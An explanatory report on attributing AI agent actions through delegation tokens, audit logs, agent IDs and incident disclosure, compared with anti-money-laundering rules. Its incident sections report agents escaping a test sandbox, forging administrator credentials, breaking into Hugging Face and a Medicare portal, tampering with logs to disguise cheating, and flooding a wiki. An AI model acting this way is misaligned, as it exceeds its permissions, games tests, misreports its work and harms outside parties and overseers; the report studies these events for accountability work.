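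*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates how a company using Amazon's cloud can do something similar for agents on its engineers' laptops. Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex pass a session number to the tools they launch. The company's login system can add that number to the token, along with whether a person or an agent is acting, and Amazon's activity log then records both. An administrator who finds stored files missing could look up the session responsible. The method covers only one cloud provider's logs and relies on agents identifying themselves, which Steele says they generally do.

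Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well for a single handover. But the hotel payment comes after three handovers, and they know of no widely deployed token format that carries a record of the whole chain in a form every recipient can verify.

### Tokens that agents can narrow but not widen

A chain of names doesn't stop the sub-agent from spending the traveller's whole budget. Each agent should therefore pass on no more authority than it received, and preferably less. Engineers call this scope attenuation. For the hotel, it could work like this:

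| Step | Handover | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveller to assistant | Buy a flight, book a hotel | €700 | 24 hours |
| 2 | Assistant to booking agent | Book and pay for a room at the Miramar | €250 | 1 hour |
| 3 | Booking agent to sub-agent | Pay the Miramar | €220 | 10 minutes |

With an ordinary signed token, the booking agent would have to ask the issuer for a narrower version, because any change would invalidate the signature. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which avoids this by having each agent add a block of text to the token, signed with its own key. The block names the next agent, its limits and the purpose of the handover. Agents can't alter earlier blocks. The payment service checks all the signatures and compares the request with the limits in every block, so a €1,000 limit in the booking agent's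 block would make the check fail.

With the chain above, the payment service would reject a payment to the Mirador, even if the booking agent had written "Mirador" in step 3, because step 2 allows only the Miramar. If the assistant had written "Mirador" in step 2, the payment would go through, but the chain would show where the wrong name first appeared.

This depends on the payment service being able to interpret the limits. AIP's simplest policies cover only tools, spending, the number of handovers and expiry, so naming a permitted hotel requires a more complex policy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If the start-up writes "book hotel" and the booking company writes "create reservation", software can't determine whether the second is narrower than the first. An instruction such as "somewhere quiet" is even harder for software to interpret.

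AIP also does not keep a running total of spending. The booking agent could let two sub-agents spend €220 each, and both payments would pass even though together they exceed the €250 limit. Prakash leaves that tally to the software running the agents.

Expiry times are also a weak protection against fast software. A sub-agent that makes two requests a second can make 1,200 before a ten-minute token expires. Tallam cites work by Parakhin (2026) that instead limits how many times a token can be used, so an agent with a token for one payment can make only one, however fast it runs.

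The signatures protect the chain from changes but don't hide its contents. If the booking agent showed the chain to the hotel, the hotel would learn that the traveller was willing to pay €250 and would have little reason to offer the room for €220.

### How well did AIP perform?

Prakash tested versions of AIP written in Rust and Python. Checking a simple token with no handovers between agents took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes. A token with two added handovers, like the one for the hotel, was about 1.2 to 1.3 kilobytes and took 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds to check. In ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 0.086% of the total time. All the tests ran on one computer, so they leave out network delays, but they suggest that the cryptography is unlikely to slow agents down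 noticeably.

AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test. Prakash chose six kinds of attack and repeated each 100 times:

- using a tool that the token didn't permit
- delegating more times than the token allowed
- presenting an expired token
- presenting a token signed with the wrong key
- leaving the purpose of a handover blank
- altering the token

An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six attacks. It let through the extra delegation and the blank purpose because it has no rules about either. Repeating the same attack 100 times shows that the software behaves consistently, so the result is closer to six successes than to 600. This is good evidence that AIP enforces its own rules, but little evidence of how well it would stop attackers who look for ways around them. For instance, an agent could satisfy the rule against blank purposes by writing something meaningless.

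Prakash lists several attacks that AIP doesn't prevent. An agent may misuse a power it legitimately holds, or work with other agents to do so. A thief can reuse a stolen token until it expires. An agent may also sign a false statement that it completed the job correctly, since by default nobody else checks it. For example, the sub-agent could report that it had paid the right hotel when it hadn't.

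### Authority and execution

Software companies already use shared trace numbers to follow requests through their systems. The first program attaches a number to its request, every later program passes it on, and each step records which step called it. If the start-up, the booking company and the payment service all did this, an investigator could search for one number and see every step of the booking.

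But Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that a trace answers the wrong question. They distinguish two graphs. The execution graph shows which action caused which. The authority graph shows who delegated to whom, and each action belongs to one of the delegations in it. The two can differ, as in this invented log from the booking company:

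| Time | Action | Trace | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:50 | Booking agent looks up rooms for the traveller | T1 | D2 |
| 20:50 | Booking agent looks up rooms for another customer in the same batch | T1 | K2 |
| 20:52 | Sub-agent tries to pay, but the connection fails | T2 | D3 |
| 20:55 | Sub-agent tries again and pays the Mirador | T3 | D3 |

An investigator who searched for T1 would find another customer's request and miss the payment. Searching for D2 and its child D3 would return only the three relevant entries.

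Mishra and Sharad also prove that nobody can always recover the last column from the others. The missing information is a list that pairs each logged action with the delegation it took place under. If nothing in the log depends on this list, then two different lists are compatible with the same log, and no analysis can tell which is correct. This follows almost directly from the assumption. Real logs often contain clues, such as the hotel's name or the price, that make one list much more likely than another. Reconstructions based on these clues are still guesses, and the proof doesn't show how often they are wrong.

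One solution is a gateway between agents and their tools. It labels every action with the delegation it falls under, that delegation's parent, the agent, and the authenticated person or service behind the action. It also describes the action with a standard verb such as "read" or "share". If the delegation is unknown, the gateway records that.

Mishra and Sharad tested existing methods in a simulation of 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three kinds of work. They measured the share of a delegation's actions that each method found. Grouping by trace number found a median of 6% when agents did many things in parallel and 4% when they made repeated attempts. Grouping actions that happened close together found a median of 100%, but in the worst 5% of delegations it found at most 79% for parallel work and 68% for repeated attempts. A method that combined these clues found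 every action, but left more than a thousand possible ways to divide the actions between delegations. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text attributes some of them to different methods, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the general pattern.

The third kind of work, in which agents start other agents, is the most like the hotel booking. The median found using trace numbers alone was 100%, because each delegation in the simulation happened to produce one connected trace. Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of the setup. Still, their strongest evidence against trace numbers comes from parallel work and repeated attempts rather than from chains of agents.

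The gateway's perfect score on the actions it covered was guaranteed, because the same gateway supplied the correct answers. In a smaller test with real tools, its labels increased the size of a log entry from 341 to 588 bytes and usually delayed an action by less than 0.3 milliseconds. Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for analysing logs.

### Where the chain breaks

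A gateway can monitor only the actions that pass through it. The start-up could attach the number D2 to its request, but the booking company would have to record the number and pass it on. The booking company may have no reason to trust the start-up's login system and no way to check that the earlier part of the chain is genuine. Some services don't check anything. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic examined about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents and found that none had authentication.

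If the number gets lost, investigators have to match entries across the companies' logs. The start-up's log might list hotel request 7781 at 20:50, the booking company's might list job A9 at 18:50 because it uses a different time zone, and the payment service's might list only a charge of €220. Another guest may have paid the same price in the same minute. Otsuka and colleagues report that no standard makes such logs consistent or even compatible in format.

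One number shared by every company would solve the matching problem, but it would also let the companies link their records of the traveller, as a shared agent identifier would. Otsuka and colleagues see no current framework that both supports investigations and prevents this kind of linking. Pairwise numbers are a partial solution. The start-up and the booking company would use one number for the job, and the booking company and the payment service would use another. Only the booking company could connect the two, so the traveller would need its cooperation even when it was at fault.

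People can also break the chain by copying text from one agent to another. Suppose the traveller dislikes the assistant's booking service and pastes the proposed itinerary into another company's agent. The second agent's record correctly shows that the traveller gave the instruction, but not that the text came from the assistant, which may have copied the wrong hotel's address from a misleading web page. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a separate graph of where information came from, alongside the one showing who delegated to whom. But software would have to recognise the pasted text, and checking everything users paste would be intrusive.

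Some agents affect each other without delegating. Two hotels' pricing agents might each raise prices after seeing the other do so, or several travellers' assistants might follow advice that another agent posted on a public forum. Without delegation, there is no token to narrow and no parent agent to record, so even a complete authority graph would show each agent acting separately for its own user. Finding the connection requires records of what each agent read and when, and these reveal much more about users than a record of delegations does.

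### Has anyone solved this in practice?

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no deployed protocol could cryptographically prove which person had authorised an action at the third or fourth step of a chain. The hotel payment is at the third step. AIP can produce such a proof in a test, but Prakash had not tried it in a production system with real users.

The finding probably still holds. In September, Surapani and colleagues published a review of 89 sources covering work up to the middle of the year. They asked whether people could trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably met all three conditions from end to end. This test is broader than the one in April, and some deployments may still pass it, most likely those within a single company that controls all the agents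 and logs.

Survey evidence is thin and comes from Gravitee, which has an interest in the answer because it sells software for managing APIs and agents. In 2026 it found that 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents, which Otsuka and colleagues cite as a sign of how little oversight there is. An organisation can see every message without knowing whose instruction started the exchange, so the share that can trace an action to a person may well be lower. The same survey found that organisations were 82% confident in their ability to govern agents but on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of those they had deployed.

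Engineers are working on standards, but the proposals overlap. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. One now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth. An IETF working group has adopted the AIMS draft since Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it.

The session on delegation at the IETF's November 2026 meeting was called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. The agenda listed five-minute talks on three uses: keeping records for end users, managing companies' cloud systems, and auditing audio and text. It allotted ten minutes to a draft charter, which would define a working group's task, and half an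 hour to open discussion of the task's scope.

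## Do identifiers and records help when an agent causes harm?

Even if every company involved in the hotel booking had recorded the complete chain of delegation, nobody would look at the records until the traveller arrived at the Miramar and found no reservation. Someone would then have to work out whose software paid the wrong hotel, stop it from doing the same to other travellers and get the €220 back. Identifiers and records help with some of these tasks more than others.

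| Task | What helps most | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Real-time monitoring, or regular review of activity records | People who act on a warning |
| Finding who is responsible | An agent ID and identity binding | Other evidence that agrees with the ID |
| Stopping the agent | An agent ID with a contact for the deployer | A deployer that responds and can find every running copy |
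| Obtaining redress | Identity binding to find whom to claim from, and activity records as proof | A law or contract that makes someone pay |

An ID helps little with the first task, because the airline can read the assistant's ID, 8c41f7, on every request without learning that the assistant has the wrong Friday.

### Two scenarios from the IDs paper

Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that visits many websites to find products and media to recommend to its user. Without the user's knowledge, it starts to malfunction, spamming forums and overloading services. Each service blocks the agent and reports its ID to the deployer, which can then investigate and shut it down.

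The services could manage some of this without IDs. Each could cancel the agent's API token or block its IP address, but the agent could still cause trouble at services it hadn't yet visited. The services could also notify the user, who might stop the agent without the deployer's help. Chan and colleagues therefore present IDs as a backup for when users are careless or have many agents running in the background. They acknowledge that the disruption might not matter much and that the deployer might not respond.

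In another scenario, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts sub-agents, possibly with several deployers, and the sub-agents place the calls through a telephone service. The service stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police use the IDs to find the deployers, get a warrant if they need one, and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

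Without IDs, the police could ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses, if the telephone service had recorded them. That could take longer and might require another warrant. Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only speed up this investigation rather than make it possible. But if the sub-agents made 2,000 calls a day, finding the user five days sooner would prevent 10,000 calls.

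A scammer could avoid all this by choosing deployers that don't issue IDs or by running the agents on their own hardware. The telephone service could respond by requiring an ID from every agent, but it would first have to recognise which callers were agents.

Both scenarios are hypothetical, and no known study has compared incident response with and without IDs under controlled conditions. Researchers could do this by giving teams the same simulated incidents, half of them with IDs, and measuring how quickly each team reached the deployer and how often it accused the wrong party. For now, the best evidence comes from real incidents, where researchers have to judge what effect an ID had.

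### A record that nobody had read

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

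Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the response to the breach through emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

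For up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI did not know what its records contained, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. Neither delay was caused by a missing record, so a rule requiring OpenAI to keep logs would not have shortened either. A rule requiring it to delete logs after 30 days could have left nothing to find. Faster review would have shortened the first delay, and a reporting deadline would have shortened the second.

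An ID would probably have changed little. It could have given Services Australia a contact at OpenAI in June, but the tabled documents show that the agency investigated only after the September email. By then OpenAI needed a contact at the agency, which an agent's ID doesn't provide.

Two months also passed before anyone noticed that a Claude agent had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. The police could have used an ID to find out which company to contact, but only once they had reason to doubt the tip.

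Such delays are not rare. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two further incidents that it rated "critical".

### Alarms that did not stop the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they escaped it and looked for the answers to the test.

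OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff had several chances to intervene:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to the test but let it continue |
| July 5 | After another alarm, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline and rebuild it |
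| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | A further alarm at OpenAI leads to a new investigation |
| July 20 | The two companies connect their cases |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |

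On June 27 the monitoring worked, and staff knew whose agents had triggered it, so an ID would have added nothing. Staff needed to recognise how serious the activity was, and someone needed the authority to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not, in early July, know about the message board or understand its significance, even though colleagues had seen agents use it in May.

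Ezell and colleagues distinguish an incident, which causes harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly do so. Aviation and other safety-critical fields collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, because both can show what needs fixing. By that standard, the June alarm deserved an investigation even though no outside company had yet reported any damage.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, which had focused on coding agents inside the company. It says the expanded system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for, and earlier alarms had not been enough. It may therefore matter more that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert.

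### Whose agents were they?

Hugging Face noticed an attack by AI agents and had a detailed record of it, but didn't know who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company describes a log of more than 17,000 events and says it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It also didn't know which model the agents used, or whether that model ran on a commercial service or the attacker's own hardware.

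Even reading the log was difficult. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. This let the company finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files their own agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. While investigating, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account the agents had used for storage.

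An ID that named OpenAI and gave an emergency contact could have saved several days. Hugging Face detected the attack in the week of July 13, but the companies didn't connect it to OpenAI until July 20. On July 19, agents at OpenAI broke through more of the company's own controls, which an earlier warning might have prevented.

But the agents would have had to carry the ID, and they were evading the controls around them. They reached Hugging Face through flaws in OpenAI's software and through other people's accounts and services. If OpenAI had attached IDs at the approved exit from its network, traffic that left another way would not have had them. Even if the original request had an ID, an intermediary could have dropped it when sending a new request. IDs are most dependable when an agent makes mistakes along its normal route, as when the travel assistant entered the wrong date on the airline's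 website.

Hugging Face was unsure who the operator was for only a few days. Outsiders had more difficulty identifying who ran the agents that filled a dormant German wiki with messages. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The activity record was therefore public, but Nolan (2026) describes the Reuters report's evidence of OpenAI's involvement as circumstantial, supplemented by comments from unnamed employees. OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters published the report.

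An ID on those posts would have helped more than in any of the other cases. The researchers could have identified the company without relying on employees to talk, and the wiki's owner would have known where to complain. As at Hugging Face, this assumes the agents couldn't post without their IDs.

### Stopping hundreds of agents

A victim can often shut an agent out without knowing whose it is. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines before it learned that OpenAI was responsible. But these steps protected only Hugging Face, and OpenAI had to stop the agents.

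In the IDs paper, the deployer stops one malfunctioning instance, but the Hugging Face incident involved many more. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated the agents' behaviour, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that about 700 joined the attack. Blocking a single instance would have achieved little. The agents coordinated by leaving messages, so records of which agent started which others would not have revealed the whole group.

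The useful identifier would have been one for the test or the model. OpenAI began stopping the active tests on July 20. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work with the family of experimental models involved, but on July 29 it found another version still in use. It is now developing a way to find and halt tests by agent, workload or type of test. Companies can keep an inventory of their tests and models without showing the identifiers to anyone else.

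### Telling the people affected

OpenAI's agents had also used accounts belonging to people unconnected to the tests. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the attack involved four such accounts on four services, and that it would notify the services directly. Account holders often have difficulty detecting this kind of use themselves, because when an agent logs in with their password, its activity may look like their own.

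At other times, people inside the company knew about an incident and outsiders didn't. Some OpenAI employees knew about the wiki for weeks before Reuters reported it, according to Nolan. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Australian officials were furious that OpenAI took months to reveal the Medicare breach. Better identifiers would not have prevented either delay, since OpenAI already knew that the agents were its own.

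On September 16, OpenAI published six more incident reports and a disclosure framework. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. A legal duty to disclose would be more dependable, because a company can change disclosure rules it wrote itself.

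The reporting duty in one American bill could miss even an incident that the bill's sponsors cited as an example. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models on government orders and to report certain events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. However, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the reporting duty applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it even if it had met one of the other conditions.

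People who never hear of an incident can't seek redress, and those who do may not know what they can claim. Identifying the company behind the agent shows them whom to ask for compensation, but the company may not have to pay. The traveller has a contract with the travel start-up, so an activity record showing the wrong hotel would be useful evidence. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no contract covering an attack by OpenAI's test agents. Criminal law often requires intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agents to break in. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, describes AI accessing systems without human intervention as a new and evolving kind of cyber risk.

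### When the evidence points to the wrong person

The agents in the Hugging Face attack logged in with credentials that real users had accidentally exposed online, so an investigator who looked only at the account names could have accused those users. Suspicion also fell on Modal, a cloud company. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face updated its description of the attack to make clear that Modal had not been hacked. The agents had launched the attack from an unsecured service run by one of Modal's customers.

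A stolen agent ID could mislead people in the same way. Binding an ID to each request makes the ID harder to copy, but doesn't help if an attacker controls the system that issues IDs. During the July incident, agents forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's software accepted as genuine. If similar software had issued agent IDs, an attacker might have obtained a validly signed ID in another agent's name.

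If someone compromises an ID, Chan and colleagues recommend telling everyone who can access it. The July investigation also supports their warning against relying on an ID alone. The companies connected their cases through matching credentials, a server name and a shared storage account, which together were much stronger evidence than any one of them.

Suppose the airline reports that 8c41f7 bought a second ticket at 21:15, and the traveller denies it. The start-up should check whether its record shows the assistant making that purchase. If it doesn't, someone may have copied the ID. But the start-up might also have an incomplete record or a reason to hide its mistake, so the bank's payment data would help check both companies' records. Agents can interfere with records too. Greenblatt reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look like success.

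## What do the rules against money laundering teach?

Rules against money laundering require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious behaviour. Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look legitimate. Like agent IDs and activity records, these rules are meant to let others trace harm to the people responsible. The United States has had them for more than fifty years, so their costs and side effects have become clear, although people still disagree about how well they work.

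### A bank's duties

Suppose a company called Harbour Trading opens an account at an American bank. The bank first verifies the company's name, registration and tax number. It then has to find the beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. If the bank considers Harbour Trading a high risk, it must look further, for instance into where the money comes from.

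Once the account is open, the bank watches for transactions that don't fit the customer's business. It must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not it suspects anything. It must also file a suspicious activity report if it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

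When Harbour Trading sends $3,000 or more to a customer of another bank, its bank must pass on the sender's name, address and account number. Bankers call this the travel rule, because the details travel with the money. Banks generally have to keep their records for five years.

Congress and the Treasury added these duties in stages, according to FinCEN's (2026) proposal to reform them. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' compliance programmes, and a 2001 law made the programmes compulsory and added a requirement to identify customers. The programme rules now cover eleven kinds of business, including casinos, insurers and dealers in jewels. Many other countries have similar laws, based on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989.

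### The counterparts for agents

Each duty has a rough counterpart in the proposals for agents:

| Bank's duty | Counterpart for agents | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Identity binding | The start-up checks who the traveller is before the assistant can spend money |
| Find the real owner | Identity binding that reaches past intermediaries | An investigator can find the company behind the assistant's brand name |
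| Watch transactions | Real-time monitoring | Software pauses the €400 payment until the traveller confirms it |
| Report suspicion | Incident reports | The airline tells the start-up that 8c41f7 is making fraudulent bookings |
| Pass on the sender's details | An ID or a record of delegation attached to each request | The payment service learns whose instruction the sub-agent is following |
| Keep records | Activity records with a fixed storage period | The start-up keeps the traveller's approval until after the trip |

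The travel rule is especially relevant to the delegation chain, since a payment may pass through several banks much as the hotel booking passes through several agents. But services have no shared vocabulary for what an agent may do, whereas a name and an account number mean the same thing at every bank. The rule also requires banks to send the details to the next bank, but doesn't require anyone to give them to a shop. A version for agents could likewise send details to the payment service without telling the hotel where the traveller lives.

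*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. A cloud company already counts the hours each customer uses its chips so that it can bill for them, and it can convert those hours into a number of calculations. The company would receive warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of a threshold, so that it could prepare the checks.

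The cloud company would then verify the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners, and ask about the general purpose of the work. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government and record which customers it accepted or refused. None of this would require it to read customers' data.

Egan and Heim suggested a threshold based on the computing power used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it in 2023. The scheme would not help trace the €400 flight, because it covers the training of models, and Egan and Heim left everyday use for later work. They did consider an AI system that tries to rent computing power for itself, perhaps to make copies of itself. They wanted providers to ensure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

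In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule. It would make cloud companies verify foreign customers, keep records and tell the government when foreigners train large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. AGORA's policy database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as not enacted. A narrower chip export rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires recipients of certain exports to China to apply "rigorous" KYC procedures so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely.

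"Know your agent" schemes are closer to the travel example. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and businesses to make three checks before an agent does anything consequential. The airline would first check the digital signature of the company running the assistant, then whether the traveller's permission covers this purchase and is still valid. Finally, it would apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation. The traveller would get a receipt and a way to challenge the purchase.

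Loosemore expects many agents to work through the user's own browser and look like ordinary customers. Only the airline's limits would then apply. Some companies sell "know your agent" products. Otsuka and colleagues report that Vouched, one such company, extends identity checks designed for people to cover software.

Another proposal builds on the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that already identifies companies in financial markets. According to *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026), GLEIF, the foundation behind the codes, wants to use a verifiable version to establish who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long. The travel start-up could use its code to show which registered company is behind the assistant, but the code would not identify the traveller's particular instance.

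### Do the reports help catch criminals?

American businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 financial year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The UK received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*.

Investigators never open most American cash reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed FinCEN's data on about 167 million reports from 2014 to 2023. Its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. The figure does not show how many of the opened reports were useful.

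Suspicious activity reports appear to attract more interest from law enforcement than cash reports do. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large banks reported that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. For cash reports, the average was 0.44%. The institute represents banks, which would like to file fewer reports, and its measure leaves out investigators who read a report without contacting the bank.

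Investigators describe the same reports as essential. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority, the IRS (2026), searched the reports in 94% of their cases in the 2025 financial year. In almost 89% of their investigations, the main suspect appeared in at least one report, and cases that used reports had a 98% conviction rate over three years. But a suspect can appear in a report that contributed nothing to the case, and the IRS gives no conviction rate for cases without reports. A better indication of the reports' value is that 11.7% of the investigations began with one.

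In a survey of about 1,400 users of FinCEN's database, 91% called the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results.

### How much money do the authorities recover?

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. According to his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), criminals make about $3 trillion a year worldwide, the authorities intercept about $3 billion, and businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol cautioned that the data are poorly validated and the methods inconsistent, so his findings can't be definitive.

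European estimates are higher but still low. The EU's police agency, Europol, calculated that between 2010 and 2014 authorities froze or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%, according to Statewatch's *EU: Crime pays well, says Europol report* (2016). A later report, quoted by Paulic in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, estimated yearly revenue from nine criminal markets at between €92 billion and €188 billion. Seized assets were 4.4% of the lower revenue estimate and 2.2% of the higher one. The report concluded that the true share was below 2%, because even the higher estimate was certainly too low. In all these calculations, the amount criminals earn is the least certain number and has a large effect on the result.

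Recovered money is also only one possible benefit. If a fraudster gives up because banks ask too many questions, the authorities recover nothing, but the rules have prevented a crime. Nazzari and Reuter looked for such an effect in a 2025 review of the research, which Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarises. They found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive. This doesn't rule out deterrence, because nobody can observe how much laundering there would be without the rules, but there is little evidence for it.

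Nazzari and Reuter did find evidence that the reports help investigators build cases against drug traffickers, people smugglers and other criminals. Pol's ratio leaves out the value of convicting these criminals, so it probably understates the benefits. But that doesn't mean the benefits exceed the costs, because most of the evidence that the reports help doesn't show what investigators could have achieved without them.

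A few reports can also account for much of the money. British authorities restrained or seized a record £383 million in the year to March 2025 after businesses asked for consent to carry out suspicious transactions. One request accounted for more than £103 million of that, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. So a low average doesn't prove that a government could safely discard most reports, unless it could tell beforehand which ones would matter.

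The costs are easier to see, though most published figures come from parties with an interest in them. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, estimated that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the US in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide, as Egan and Heim report. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study spent about $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people. That comes to roughly $3,750 for each suspicious activity report, although the money also paid for identity checks and cash reports. Banks in another of the institute's surveys spent an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. If checks on an agent buying a €400 flight cost anything like this much, no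 company could afford them.

### Unwanted effects

A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a criminal but usually risks very little if it reports an innocent customer, so it has reason to report whenever it is in doubt. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer describes reports based largely on cash activity, thresholds, or unusual but lawful behaviour, many of which left out the information investigators needed. When FinCEN proposed its reforms in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork", as quoted by FinCEN.

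Deployers could behave the same way. If a regulator fined the travel start-up for every fraud it missed, the start-up might report every traveller who changed a destination twice or booked at 3 a.m. The regulator would receive more reports, and the serious ones would be harder to find.

Banks can also avoid the risk by refusing the customer. Financial institutions often cut ties with whole countries, which makes it harder for people in poor countries to use financial services. South Sudan, which has been unable to meet the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations, has struggled to get international finance and has received less development aid, according to Global Anticorruption Blog.

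Refusing everyone in a high-risk group shuts out many people who have done nothing wrong. The 19 American banks classed about 2.36 million customers as high risk. They filed suspicious activity reports on a median of roughly 6% of these customers, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%. An airline that refused every agent from an unfamiliar deployer might likewise turn away hundreds of ordinary travellers for each fraudster.

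Thresholds create a different problem, because people can stay below them. Someone who knows that banks report cash transactions above $10,000 can hide $18,000 by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Splitting transactions to avoid a report, which bankers call structuring, is now a crime in the US. In 2017, structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks that recorded alerts by type.

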